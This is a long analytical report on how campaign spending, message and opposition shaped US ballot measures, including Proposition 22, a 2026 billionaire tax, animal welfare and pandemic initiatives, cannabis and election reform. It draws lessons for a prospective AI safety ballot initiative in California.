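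The guides shifted the vote in the intended direction on 10 of the 12 measures. They did not change turnout or the number of people who left a measure blank, so they must have changed how people voted. Rogers and Middleton estimate that two of the measures that failed would have passed without the mailing. They found no sign that a recommendation to vote no worked better than a recommendation to vote yes, but this was not a strong test because there were only four yes recommendations. A smaller precinct experiment by Keane and Nickerson (2012) also found that campaigning moved votes, but it tested only a no campaign.

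Defend Oregon's finances resembled those of a possible AI safety campaign. Seven donors, who gave between $600,000 and $5.3 million each, supplied 80 percent of its 2008 budget. By Gerber's definition, it was an economic group, the kind whose spending was expected to have no effect. But the experiment measured the effect of one extra mailing while other campaigns were already running. It did not test what happens when the other side responds with $100 million of television advertising.

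Opponents still have some advantages. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that opponents' money is about a third more effective, although the underlying coefficients are nearly identical. Supporters also have to pay for signatures before they can start persuading voters. The largest difference between the two sides is probably their willingness to pay. The same study found that opponents spend most when the economic stakes are high and the costs fall on few industries. Rules for frontier developers would put large costs on a handful of companies and spread the benefits over everyone. That makes it hard to raise money for such rules, but it doesn't make the money less persuasive, so rich donors could make up some of the difference.

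All of these studies use elections from 2008 or earlier, when campaigns were much smaller. Only 2 percent of the campaigns in de Figueiredo and colleagues' data spent $20 million or more, which would be over $60 million today. For larger campaigns, we have only individual cases, in which we can't separate the effect of money from other factors.

### When companies pay for a yes vote

In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies put about $200 million into the campaign for Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as independent contractors despite a 2019 state law that would have made many drivers employees. Unions and other opponents had about $20 million. The measure passed with 59 percent of the vote and later survived a court challenge.

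Proposition 22 is evidence against the idea that money spent supporting a measure is wasted, but the companies behind it had an unusual advantage. Millions of Californians already used their apps, and the companies had warned that they might cut back or stop their service if they lost, so a cautious voter could vote yes to keep things as they were. With an AI safety initiative, the AI companies' opponents would be asking for the change, and the companies could warn that popular products would disappear if it passed.

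Two years later, gambling interests paid for two sports betting measures and lost both. Proposition 26 would have allowed betting at tribal casinos and racetracks, and Proposition 27 would have allowed it online. LAist reported that tribal casino owners were the largest funders of the campaigns for Proposition 26 and against Proposition 27. Online betting companies paid for Proposition 27, and nearly all the largest contributions against Proposition 26 came from cardrooms, which feared that a clause about lawsuits could close them. Together, the campaigns raised more than $400 million. The Coronado Times' *California Election Results* recorded about 33 percent in favour of Proposition 26 and 18 percent in favour of Proposition 27.

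About half of the participants in California's 2022 sports betting contest got what they paid for, though people often cite it as proof that money can't buy an election. The cardrooms stopped Proposition 26, and the tribes kept the online betting companies out of California by defeating Proposition 27. The tribes may not have needed to spend so much, since Proposition 27 got only 18 percent of the vote and would probably have lost to a far cheaper campaign.

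Proposition 45, an industry-backed measure sponsored by the California Chamber of Commerce, also failed in 2026. It would have set deadlines for environmental reviews of housing, water, broadband and transit projects, and for lawsuits about those reviews. Supporters spent $41 million and opponents spent $30 million, according to *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). With about 76 percent of votes counted, 55.7 percent were against the measure and 44.3 percent were for it.

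Proposition 45's largest donor was Building a Better California, a committee funded partly by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt. *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposed the measure, lists data center developers among the backers. Woody Little of the No on 45 campaign called the result a message to "corporate developers, utilities and data center builders." The campaign evidently thought mentioning data centers would help, which is consistent with the local votes against data centers on the same day. AI companies that asked Californians for a yes vote might face the same hostility.

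Of these four measures, only Proposition 22 passed, and it was the only one whose opponents had little money. That agrees with a 2001 study by Elizabeth Garrett and Gerber, which found that spending in support of a measure can work when nobody spends against it. AI safety donors could not expect AI companies to spend nothing against their measures.

California's Proposition 103 is an older example of a measure that beat rich opponents. It cut car insurance rates and passed narrowly in 1988, although insurers spent tens of millions of dollars opposing it and promoting rival measures. Drivers were angry about their own premiums. An AI safety campaign would have to find an issue that voters felt as directly, and harm to children from chatbots is probably closer to that than loss of control over a frontier model.

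### Proposition 40 and the measures written to cancel it

Proposition 40, the billionaire tax of 2026, is the best recent guide to the opposition that an AI safety initiative might face, because much of the money for the campaign against it came from technology fortunes. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the measure, which would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of about 200 Californian billionaires and spent most of the money on health care. It was losing 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent when the Associated Press called the race (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*).

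Hong reports that supporters raised $33.5 million and that wealthy opponents contributed $378.4 million, about 11 times as much. The opponents' total also includes money for Propositions 41 and 42, which technology billionaires put on the same ballot to cancel the tax. *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America* (Griffiths, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figures for each measure just before the election. Opponents of Proposition 40 itself had raised $140.5 million, about four times as much as supporters. Campaigns for and against Proposition 42 had raised another $172.7 million.

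Most of the opposition money went through Building a Better California, which raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The committee gave $10 million of its money to Proposition 45, which had nothing to do with the tax.

A four-to-one spending advantage may have only twice the effect. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that extra money has less and less effect, and they modelled a campaign's effect as growing with the square root of its budget. Under that model, if supporters of Proposition 40 had raised another $33 million, opponents would have needed about $62 million more to cancel it out. This is only an illustration, because the model comes from much smaller campaigns. Still, the tax would have passed if 3 percent of voters had switched sides, which suggests that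 a better-funded yes campaign might have won.

It is also hard to say how much money affected the result. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, notes that the tax was popular early in the year but polls had turned against it before the election. A successful campaign against the tax would produce that pattern, but so might the opposition of Governor Newsom, both candidates for governor, the California Teachers Association, the California Medical Association and the state's Planned Parenthood affiliates. Democratic voters trust many of these opponents, and might have followed them after a much cheaper campaign.

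*Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) reports that the same electorate approved a tax on high incomes, so Californians were not simply against taxing the rich. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, opponents of the billionaire tax claimed that it would drive employers out of the state and deprive schools of money. They also claimed that the legislature could extend it to ordinary people's savings without another vote.

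In that last argument, opponents cited the measure's amendment clause as a reason to vote against it. An AI initiative needs a clause that lets legislators update the law, because the technology changes fast, and opponents could attack that clause in the same way.

Spending so much to oppose the tax made financial sense. Supporters said in the voter guide that Brin was worth nearly $300 billion. If so, the tax would have cost him about $15 billion, and a $102 million contribution was less than 1 percent of that. AI companies would presumably make a similar calculation. Hiring auditors would cost them much less than halting the training of their next model, so they should spend less to fight a modest measure, though such a measure would also add less to what the legislature already passes.

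The countermeasures gave opponents a second way to win. The Secretary of State warned voters that Proposition 40 might not become law even with a majority if Proposition 41 or 42 got more yes votes. OpenAI's rival chatbot measure of December 2025 relied on the same rule.

The billionaires opposing the tax had to pay for petitions for competing measures before they knew whether the tax would qualify. When it did, on June 17, officials were still checking the signatures on those petitions, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*. Supporters had to persuade voters to approve one measure and reject two others, and the union's $32 million had to pay for all three arguments.

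Proposition 42 prohibits new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave $159 million to the yes campaign. The campaign's advertisements presented the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Firefighters' and police officers' unions promoted it, and Newsom endorsed it. It had 54 percent of the vote when nearly 60 percent of the expected votes had been counted, and Hong later reported that it had passed. Like Proposition 22, it won with very rich sponsors and much poorer opponents.

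Voters rejected Proposition 40 itself, so neither Proposition 41 nor Proposition 42 was needed to block the tax. But Proposition 42 will remain in force. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but it will first have to deal with Proposition 42's prohibition. Yu and colleagues point out that the prohibition also stops Democratic leaders who disliked the drafting of Proposition 40 from considering a differently written tax on assets. The sponsors of the tax are probably further from their goal than if they had never filed Proposition 40.

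AI safety donors who start a campaign risk prompting AI companies to respond with a measure that sounds protective, perhaps one that sets a mild statewide safety standard and bars the legislature from going further. If it passed, it could block the stronger bills that California senators are now drafting, even if the donors' own initiative had failed in the polls months earlier. Donors would be wise to test the likeliest countermeasure in a poll before they file anything, and to budget for opposing it as well as for promoting their own measure.

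## The record of animal welfare and pandemic measures

Some current funders of AI safety have paid for ballot campaigns before, on farm animals and on pandemics. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a charity funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade. It also gave $4 million to the campaign for California's Proposition 12, a farm animal measure, according to the *Ballot initiative* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. That was nearly a third of what supporters spent. Open Philanthropy's political arm and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, funded the larger of two pandemic campaigns.

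### Animal measures since 2008

Animal advocates won three statewide votes on cages between 2008 and 2018. They lost their main campaigns in 2024, and in 2026 they won two city votes on foie gras, the fattened liver of force-fed ducks and geese.

| Measure | Aim | Supporters spent | Opponents spent | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 2 (2008) | Room for hens, calves and pregnant pigs to turn around | $10.6 million | $8.9 million | 63% |
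| Massachusetts Question 3 (2016) | No sale of eggs, pork or veal from tightly confined animals | $2.7 million | $0.3 million | 78% |
| California Proposition 12 (2018) | Cage-free eggs, and minimum space for calves and pigs | $13 million | $0.4 million | 63% |
| Denver Ordinance 308 (2024) | Ban on new fur products | $0.2 million, shared with 309 | $0.4 million | 42% |
| Denver Ordinance 309 (2024) | Ban on slaughterhouses | $0.6 million | $2 million to $3.8 million | 35% |
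| Sonoma County Measure J (2024) | Ban on large factory farms | An eighth of opponents' total | Eight times supporters' total | 15% |
| Colorado Proposition 127 (2024) | Ban on hunting mountain lions and bobcats | $2.8 million | $2.3 million | 45% |
| Denver Initiative 311 (2026) | Ban on foie gras | – | – | 67% |
| Washington, D.C. Initiative 86 (2026) | Ban on foie gras | – | – | 73% |

Some of these figures are rough. The fur ban spending figure covers only the period through September 2024. Supporters of the slaughterhouse ban put their opponents' spending at nearly $2 million in a press release (PRWeb, 2024), but a count three days later put it at $3.8 million. The spending ratio for Measure J comes from the measure's own campaign. The results for Measure J and the fur ban come from incomplete vote counts. The foie gras results come from the Humane League, as quoted in *DC and Denver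 Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026).

### Why voters approved the cage laws

The three cage laws let farmers keep selling eggs, pork and veal, as long as the animals had more room. Voters could grasp the problem quickly because it is easy to picture a hen that can't spread its wings. The laws made food somewhat more expensive for voters.

Sponsors also had good reason to think the idea was popular before they filed. *How factory farmers block progress*, an essay on why legislatures seldom pass farm animal welfare laws, cites surveys finding that most voters across the political spectrum support them. According to the essay, organising a fight between two chickens can bring five years in jail in the United States, while abusing two million farmed chickens brings no punishment. Ballot initiatives suit a cause like this, which voters support and legislators ignore, but California's legislators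 no longer ignore AI safety.

Weak opposition probably helped in 2016 and 2018, but it can't be the whole explanation. Proposition 2 won 63 percent of the vote even though its opponents spent $8.9 million. Proposition 12 won the same share a decade later, when opponents spent about a twentieth as much. The comparison is imperfect because Proposition 12 was stricter and attitudes may have shifted in between.

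### Money or message in 2024

Ordinance 309 would have closed Denver's only working slaughterhouse, a lamb plant that employed 160 people. The ordinance told the city to give them priority for job training, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported, but opponents could still point to workers who would lose their jobs. That argument was easier to make because the plant's owner, Superior Farms, is employee-owned. Opponents also had a university study estimating that Denver could lose $861 million and 2,700 jobs, according to The National Provisioner. Westword's *Colorado Is a National Leader in the Lamb Industry* reported that around fifty local restaurants supported them. After the vote, their spokesman boasted in Pork Business' *Denver Voters Reject Slaughterhouse Ban* of beating activists from New Orleans and California who, he said, had used "dark money from out of state."

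Effective altruists debated on their forum whether money or the message caused the 2024 defeats. One participant compared budgets across eight votes and thought the link between money and results was clear. Opponents of the animal advocates had spent more in four of the five 2024 defeats, including a Florida vote that created a right to hunt and fish, and in none of the three earlier wins. If money did affect the results, the obvious response would be to give more.

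Another participant suggested that the causation might be reversed, with donors avoiding campaigns that already looked hopeless. An organiser of Measure J replied that before the launch, a professional firm's polling, an online survey and face-to-face polling had all found majority support in Sonoma County. Measure J then got about 15 percent of the vote. Campaigns do lower support, but a drop of 35 points or more suggests that the polls had measured sympathy for animals rather than willingness to close local farms.

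Spending can't explain all of the 2024 results. Supporters of Proposition 127 slightly outspent their opponents and lost by 10 points, while supporters of Proposition 2 had a similar spending advantage and won by 26. A national poll by Rethink Priorities had found only 8 to 20 percent support for banning slaughterhouses. Support in Denver was higher, at 35 percent, but Denver is liberal and urban, and some of its residents may have objected only to having a slaughterhouse nearby.

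The best evidence for the message is what happened in Denver two years later. Pro-Animal Future, the group behind both 2024 bans, returned with a ban on foie gras and won 67 percent. The city and the sponsor were the same, and the yes vote was 32 points higher than for the slaughterhouse ban and 25 points higher than for the fur ban. Few people in Denver eat foie gras or make a living from it. The restaurant industry did object, mostly by warning of a slippery slope to broader bans, as The Denver Focal's *Denver Voters Back Foie Gras Ban by 36 Points* (2026) reported. That is a weak argument to make against a measure that costs almost nobody anything. (It may also be correct, since the sponsors plainly want more than this.)

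Small demands are easier to win partly because they achieve less. One critic on the forum objected to the preference for popular measures, arguing that animal exploitation will end only if advocates campaign against it before the public agrees. The Measure J organiser counted the press coverage as a gain. It included stories in the *Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times* and around 100 items, including letters, in the local paper. People who want to halt frontier AI development might make the same case for a measure they expect to lose. But every legislator in the county could also see from the coverage that 85 percent of voters had rejected Measure J.

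Very ambitious measures can also fail before anyone votes. Oregon's Initiative Petition 28 would have removed the exemptions for hunting, fishing and livestock farming from the state's animal abuse laws, exposing ranchers and anglers to prosecution. The campaign submitted 142,784 signatures for the 2026 ballot, some of them collected by paid circulators, according to the Sportsmen's Alliance, an opponent. Officials accepted 104,262, short of the 117,173 needed, GearJunkie reported. The organiser suggested to supporters that a vote might still come in a future year, according to OPB (2026).

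Advocates also had a defensive win in 2026, when Coloradans rejected a constitutional right to hunt and fish. In Defense of Animals' *WATCH the Victory! Animals Win Big as Voters Reject Cruelty* treats this as a message about hunting, and notes that 24 states have adopted such a right and only Arizona's voters had rejected one before. But Colorado voters had also refused to ban mountain lion hunting two years earlier, so they may simply have wanted to keep the hunting laws as they were.

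### What the cage laws achieved

Proposition 2 required that hens, calves and pregnant pigs be able to lie down, stand up, turn around and stretch their limbs. It gave no measurements and did not take effect until 2015. Its sponsors thought they had abolished cages for hens, but egg producers argued that larger cages would comply. The state then adopted a food safety rule requiring 116 square inches per hen, about a quarter more than a sheet of letter paper, and many hens stayed in cages.

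Proposition 12 corrected this ten years later. It set a minimum of one square foot per hen from 2020, required cage-free housing from 2022, and covered products from other states. Californians who had voted against cages in November 2008 waited 13 years for a ban to take effect. Animal advocates could try again because hens' needs had not changed. If an AI law had the same flaw, correcting it ten years later might not help, because the models it was written for would be long out of use.

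The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that California's hen housing rules raised egg prices by about 22 percent on average between late 2014 and September 2016, although the effect had shrunk to about 9 percent by the end of that period. They also estimated that the state had about 35 percent fewer laying hens than it would have had without the rules. Californians had therefore already paid more for eggs when they approved the stricter law by about the same margin as the earlier one. This result is mildly encouraging for AI safety donors, whose opponents would warn about costs.

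Proposition 12 survived a challenge in the US Supreme Court, *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, but Congress may still override it. In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would stop states and localities from regulating the sale of meat according to how producers in other states raised the animals. Bollard warns in *Save Our Pigs!* that the bill would undo the pork rules in California and Massachusetts and probably local foie gras bans as well. An earlier bill with the same purpose stalled (Cragun 2024), so the pork industry has kept trying for years after losing at the ballot. AI companies could also seek a federal override if they lost a ballot vote, and federal lawmakers are already far more interested in state AI laws than they ever were in pig crates.

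### Denver's pandemic fund

Initiated Ordinance 300, on Denver's ballot in November 2021, would have raised the city's special tax on recreational marijuana from 5.5 to 7 percent. The increase would have provided about $7 million a year for pandemic research at the University of Colorado Denver's CityCenter. Three quarters of the research money would have gone to protective equipment, disinfection and building design, and the rest to policy and planning.

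The idea came from Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabriel ran and that did not have to disclose its donors. Westword's *Dark Money Group Pouring Plenty of Green Into Denver Pot Tax Initiative* reports that the university learned of the plan from the campaign, was not involved and took no position. The campaign also had not consulted the marijuana businesses that would collect the tax. The city's campaign finance administrator called it "highly unusual" for an out-of-state organization to pay for an entire city measure.

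By late September the group had put nearly $600,000 into the campaign, including over $100,000 for a signature-gathering firm, according to Complete Colorado's *Out-of-state group spending large on measure to hike Denver marijuana taxes* (2021). The outlet, which belongs to a think tank, quoted a critic who asked why the group didn't do this in Delaware, where it was registered. Delaware has no ballot initiatives. In November, 60 percent of voters rejected the measure. Westword's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Financial Footprint Stretches Across Colorado* reported that many of them had found the project "sketchy" and that it had almost no grassroots support in the city.

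The secrecy surely hurt, but the tax alone may have been enough to defeat the measure. On the same day, Coloradans rejected Proposition 119, a statewide marijuana tax increase to fund out-of-school education. Westword reported that its supporters had raised over $2.5 million and its opponents $66,346, and a former state senator had argued for it publicly.

AI safety donors could easily avoid most of Denver's mistakes by naming themselves from the start and involving the people who would have to run the programme before writing the text. Finding supporters whom local voters already know would be harder, because it takes longer than hiring a signature firm.

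### California's pandemic institute

In September 2021 the Bankman-Fried brothers' allies filed a much larger measure in California. For ten years it would have added a 0.75 percent tax on personal income above $5 million, raising between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year. Half would have gone to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, which would have funded research on detecting unknown viruses by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. The rest would have gone to public health programmes and school buildings.

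The campaign raised about $22 million. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, gave $12 million through Guarding Against Pandemics, and Open Philanthropy's political arm gave $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Because part of the measure amended the state constitution, it needed 997,139 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *Initiative to provide funding for pandemic detection and prevention programs qualifies* (2022) reported that circulators collected over 1.5 million signatures, of which more than 1.1 million were valid.

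Even so, its backers gave up on the 2022 ballot. Governor Newsom was running for re-election and sent word that he didn't want to share the ballot with a tax increase, according to *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (2024), an account of the whole campaign. Inflation and record petrol prices had also made voters wary of taxes, and Max Henderson, the former Google executive who led the campaign, admitted that voters were now thinking about the economy rather than the pandemic. The backers said in the Los Angeles Times' *California’s public health tax is dead for the year* (2022) that they had deliberately let the June 30 deadline pass so that the measure would go to voters in 2024. In *Good News/Bad News*, Govern For California, a group that opposed the tax, takes some of the credit for the delay.

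Waiting probably looked sensible. That November, voters rejected Proposition 30, a similar measure to tax high incomes, which Lyft had funded and Newsom opposed, so the pandemic tax might well have lost too. But Bankman-Fried's companies went bankrupt within days of that election. The campaign had been counting on him for the tens of millions of dollars needed for statewide advertising, and most of what it had already received was gone. By late 2023 it had $78.56. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a 2024 campaign, and none of the medical groups that had endorsed the measure gave any money. A political scientist told the *Los Angeles Times* that opponents would attack it by asking, "Why does Sam Bankman-Fried get to write the law?"

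Henderson withdrew the measure in June 2024 in return for a deal with Newsom. Under the deal, the state moved an existing medical research programme into its health agency and widened the programme's scope to include technologies for preventing pandemics (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research*, 2024). Wilkinson and Cole, in *Report on Initiatives Removed Propositions* (2024), judge that this had much the same policy effect as the initiative would have had. That is hard to accept, because the programme awarded $49 million in its first ten years (CalHHS, 2026), or about $5 million a year, whereas the new institute would have received at least $250 million a year. The donors had spent most of $22 million on what became a bargaining threat, and by the time negotiations began, people in Sacramento could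 see that the campaign had no money.

AI safety donors whose wealth is in AI company shares face a similar danger. If those shares collapsed between the petition drive and the vote, the campaign could run out of money just when it needed to advertise. A scandal at one of the companies could do nearly as much damage, even if the donors had no part in it. Donors could prevent the shortfall by paying the whole campaign budget into the committee before signature gathering begins. Limiting the damage from a scandal would require a range of donors, some with no connection to AI companies.

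### Where AI differs

Unlike the two pandemic measures, which were taxes, an AI safety initiative could pay for its auditors and inspectors through fees on frontier developers, as some of the 2026 filings in California proposed. Opponents could not then object to it as a new tax, the argument that probably contributed most to the Denver fund's defeat and the California fund's delay.

Public concern about AI may also last longer than concern about Covid did. Covid was already receding when the California measure was filed, and within ten months its sponsors thought voters had moved on. The alarm over escaped AI agents in 2026 could fade just as fast, well before the 2028 election. But AI systems are becoming more capable every few months, so new incidents are more likely than they were when the pandemic was ending. Still, a campaign can't count on a well-timed incident, so it would be safer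 with a measure that voters would approve even in a year without one.

Animal advocates can also learn from inexpensive city votes. Pro-Animal Future lost two in Denver, then won with a smaller demand. A city could regulate its own use of AI or restrict a data center, but has little practical power over how a company trains a frontier model. The first real test of a frontier AI measure would therefore probably have to be statewide, and would cost perhaps 20 times as much as the failed ballot measure for a pandemic fund in Denver, before any serious advertising.

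## The record of donor-funded campaigns across many states

The pandemic measures in Denver and California were single attempts at an untried idea. Some organisations have instead taken one policy from state to state, and their results are better evidence of what voters will accept. The Fairness Project has won nearly all its ballot campaigns on Medicaid and the minimum wage. Campaigners for legal cannabis won for two decades and then began to lose. Election reformers spent about $110 million in 2024 and lost in almost every state they tried.

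### The Fairness Project

SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, the union behind Proposition 40, set up the Fairness Project in 2015 with $5 million, according to InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *The Fairness Project (TFP)*. Dave Regan, the union's president, liked initiatives because bills "get watered down to get out of committee," as he complained in a 2014 memo quoted in Ballotpedia's *The Fairness Project*. Many AI safety donors like initiatives for the same reason.

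The group looks for policies that voters want but their legislators refuse to pass, often in Republican-controlled states. According to KPBS's *This group gets left-leaning policies passed in red states. How?* (2023), the group surveys voters early to learn whether a measure could pass, checks that the text can withstand a lawsuit, helps set up the petition drive and tests which arguments persuade the most people. Kelly Hall, its director, told Axios' *Nonprofit scores with progressive health ballot measures in red states* (2022) that ballot measures are seen as a last resort because they are hard to draft and get certified.

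Most of its best-known wins are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government pays most of the cost when a state extends Medicaid to more people. Campaigners in conservative states can therefore talk about bringing voters' federal taxes back home, which may win more votes than talking about a benefit programme.

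Local groups make the case to voters. *The Ground Game for Medicaid Expansion* (Ollove, 2018) reported that bills to expand Medicaid had failed in Nebraska six years in a row. On the night Maine's voters approved expansion in November 2017, the Nebraska state senator Adam Morfeld announced that it was "time to let the people decide." According to *Medicaid Expansion*, an account of the campaign, Morfeld then contacted people who had worked on the Maine vote, and began working with the Fairness Project and with Nebraska groups that had long pressed for expansion. Most of the campaign's money came from outside the state, at the request of people in Nebraska, with the Fairness Project supplying $1.69 million of the $2.97 million raised.

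The table gives the Fairness Project's own contributions, which were often only part of a campaign's budget.

| Measure | Fairness Project gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicaid expansion** | | |
| Maine (2017) | $1.05 million | Passed |
| Idaho (2018) | $62,000 | Passed |
| Nebraska (2018) | $1.69 million | Passed, 54–46 |
| Utah (2018) | $3.54 million | Passed, 53–47 |
| Montana (2018) | $470,000 | Failed |
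| Oklahoma (2020) | – | Passed |
| Missouri (2020) | $378,000 | Passed, 53–47 |
| South Dakota (2022) | $261,000 | Passed |
| **Minimum wage** | | |
| Arizona (2016) | $760,000 | Passed, 59–41 |
| Colorado (2016) | $1.01 million | Passed, 55–45 |
| Maine (2016) | $323,000 | Passed |
| Washington (2016) | $400,000 | Passed, 58–42 |
| Arkansas (2018) | $100,000 | Passed, 68–32 |
| Missouri (2018) | $285,000 | Passed |
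| Nebraska (2022) | – | Passed |

The one loss was in Montana, on a measure to extend an existing expansion and raise tobacco taxes. Utah's measure passed even though it raised the sales tax by 0.15 percentage points. Montana's may have done worse because the tax gave tobacco companies a reason to fight a health care measure.

The Fairness Project claimed 39 wins by August 2025, including city votes and successful campaigns against other people's measures. Its own account, *Our Campaigns*, is a little flattering because it leaves out Montana and describes the campaign against Arizona's Proposition 129 as successful, although Ballotpedia records that voters approved the proposition. Legislators in Idaho, Utah and Missouri have also weakened some of the laws that the group helped pass. Even so, its record is far better than that of California initiatives in general, about a third of which pass.

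The Fairness Project had advantages that AI safety donors would lack. KPBS reports that business and health care associations helped fund the Medicaid campaigns, so some of the affected industry was paying for a yes vote. The campaigns also took place in states where ballot campaigns are cheap. Nebraska's whole campaign raised about a third of what an average California petition drive cost in 2024.

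The Fairness Project's *News & Media* lists redistricting in Virginia as the group's first major campaign of 2026, a subject further from household budgets than its earlier work. Causes like its own did poorly in the November elections. Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026) quotes the reporter David Weigel as saying that "a host of liberal ballot initiatives failed" even though Democrats swept the elections for office. An AI safety campaign therefore shouldn't assume that a good year for friendly candidates will be good for its measure.

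### Cannabis, from medical to recreational use

The financier George Soros and Peter Lewis, who ran the insurance company Progressive, helped pay for the early medical marijuana campaigns. California voters passed the first medical marijuana law in 1996. According to Moritz College of Law's *Drugs on the Ballot*, 39 states now allow medical use and 24 allow recreational use. Voters approved medical use in 19 of those states and recreational use in 14, and legislators approved it in the rest.

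Starting with medical marijuana let campaigners appeal to voters on behalf of sick people, and voters could see how it worked before they were asked to approve recreational use. An AI campaign could do the same by proposing independent audits first and limits on capabilities later. But 16 years passed between California's medical marijuana vote in 1996 and the first recreational wins, in Colorado and Washington in 2012, and few people who worry about advanced AI think they have that long.

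Ohio shows how much a measure's text can matter. In 2015 a marijuana legalisation measure lost there by over 27 points, after voters learned that it would give ten pre-selected growers a monopoly. In 2023 Ohioans approved a different text by 57.2 to 42.8 percent. The monopoly clause probably explains much of the difference, because the Moritz researchers say that polls in 2022 showed support similar to that before the first vote. Donors with shares in an AI company would face the same suspicion of self-interest if any clause in their measure happened to benefit that company.

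Recreational marijuana measures have done badly since 2022. Voters in Arkansas rejected one that year, voters in Oklahoma rejected another in 2023 by 62 to 38 percent, and voters in North Dakota and South Dakota rejected measures in both 2022 and 2024. Campaigners had already won most of the states where winning was easy, so the later votes took place in more conservative ones. Measures limited to medical use could still pass in such states, as happened in Nebraska in 2024.

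The best-known loss was Florida's Amendment 3, a 2024 measure to legalize marijuana that failed after what *Marijuana legalization fails in Florida* (Lieb, 2024) called a costly campaign. A University of North Florida poll had found 66 percent support, six points above the 60 percent that Florida requires for a constitutional amendment. Governor Ron DeSantis and the state Republican Party opposed the measure, and DeSantis warned that it would leave a stench in the air (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The amendment won more than half the vote but fell short of 60 percent. The same result would have been enough to pass in California.

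Florida's campaigners tried again for 2026 but fell short on signatures, and no cannabis legalisation measure reached a statewide ballot that year. Massachusetts did vote on a proposal by opponents of cannabis to end recreational sales. Smart Approaches to Marijuana Action, a group from outside the state, led the campaign and largely paid for it. *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026) reports that more than 75 percent of voters said no. Only 54 percent had voted to legalise the drug in 2016, High Times notes. Some of the difference must come from unsure voters, who tend to vote no, which hurt legalisers in 2016 and helped them in 2026. But voters evidently did not regret their decision after ten years of legal shops.

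### The election reforms of 2024

In an open, or nonpartisan, primary, candidates from every party appear on one ballot and all voters can take part. Under ranked-choice voting, people rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those votes to each voter's next choice. Reformers hope both changes will lead candidates to seek support outside their own party.

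Unite America, a fund that philanthropists use to pay for election reform, ran a $70 million effort to end party primaries in six states (Riccardi and Boone, *A national campaign to lessen polarization pushes states to ditch partisan primaries*, 2024). Reformers spent $110 million in all (Associated Press, *U.S. voters soundly rejected election reform measures*, 2024). Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota rejected open primaries, ranked-choice voting or both. Washington, D.C., approved a reform, and Alaskans voted by a margin of 743 votes to keep the system they had adopted in 2020.

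Unite America had chosen its campaigns for their likely effect and their chances of winning, but before the defeat it warned in *No Matter What Happens* (2024) that it might lose all of its main campaigns on primaries.

Afterwards, the reformers mostly blamed the political parties. Nick Troiano, Unite America's director, said in OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024) that opposition from Democrats and Republicans had really hurt, and that people in such a polarised climate were suspicious of any change to voting rules. Meredith Sumpter of FairVote, which promotes ranked-choice voting, also blamed state parties, as well as a better organised national opposition, in IVN's *Parties Strike Back* (2024). John Opdycke of Open Primaries was more self-critical, saying in ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US* that "we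 weren't yet ready for prime time."

Opponents said the new systems would confuse voters and stop parties from controlling who votes in their own primaries. According to Brookings, many also argued that ranked-choice voting was too complicated and broke with the tradition of "one person, one vote."

Some reformers partly agree about the complexity. Eric Bronner of Veterans for All Voters told Newsio (*Why Voters Rejected Election Reform*, 2024) that private polling in Nevada had found much more support for nonpartisan primaries than for ranked-choice voting. Unite America's exit poll in Colorado found a similar gap. Both states voted on the two reforms as a package. Montana's primary measure, which left out ranked-choice voting, lost by two points, while Oregon's measure on ranked-choice voting alone lost by 15. If the polls were right, reformers in Nevada and Colorado combined a fairly popular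 reform with an unpopular one.

Complexity can't be the whole explanation, though. Nevada requires voters to approve a constitutional amendment at two elections. Nevadans narrowly approved the package in 2022 and rejected it by about the same margin in 2024, although the text was just as complicated the first time. Something else must have changed. Stronger opposition is a reasonable guess, though it is also the most comfortable explanation for the people who chose the policy.

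In November 2026, 61 percent of Massachusetts voters opposed an all-party primary in which the top two candidates would advance. Danielle Allen, a Harvard professor, led the campaign for it. The proposal was simpler than the 2024 packages and left out ranked-choice voting, but neither this nor having a leader from the state was enough to win. In Alaska, meanwhile, a second attempt at repeal failed more decisively than the first. *Alaskans Vote to Keep Their Model Election System—Again* (Sundlee, 2026) reports a vote of 53.6 to 46.4 percent against repeal, with 97 percent counted.

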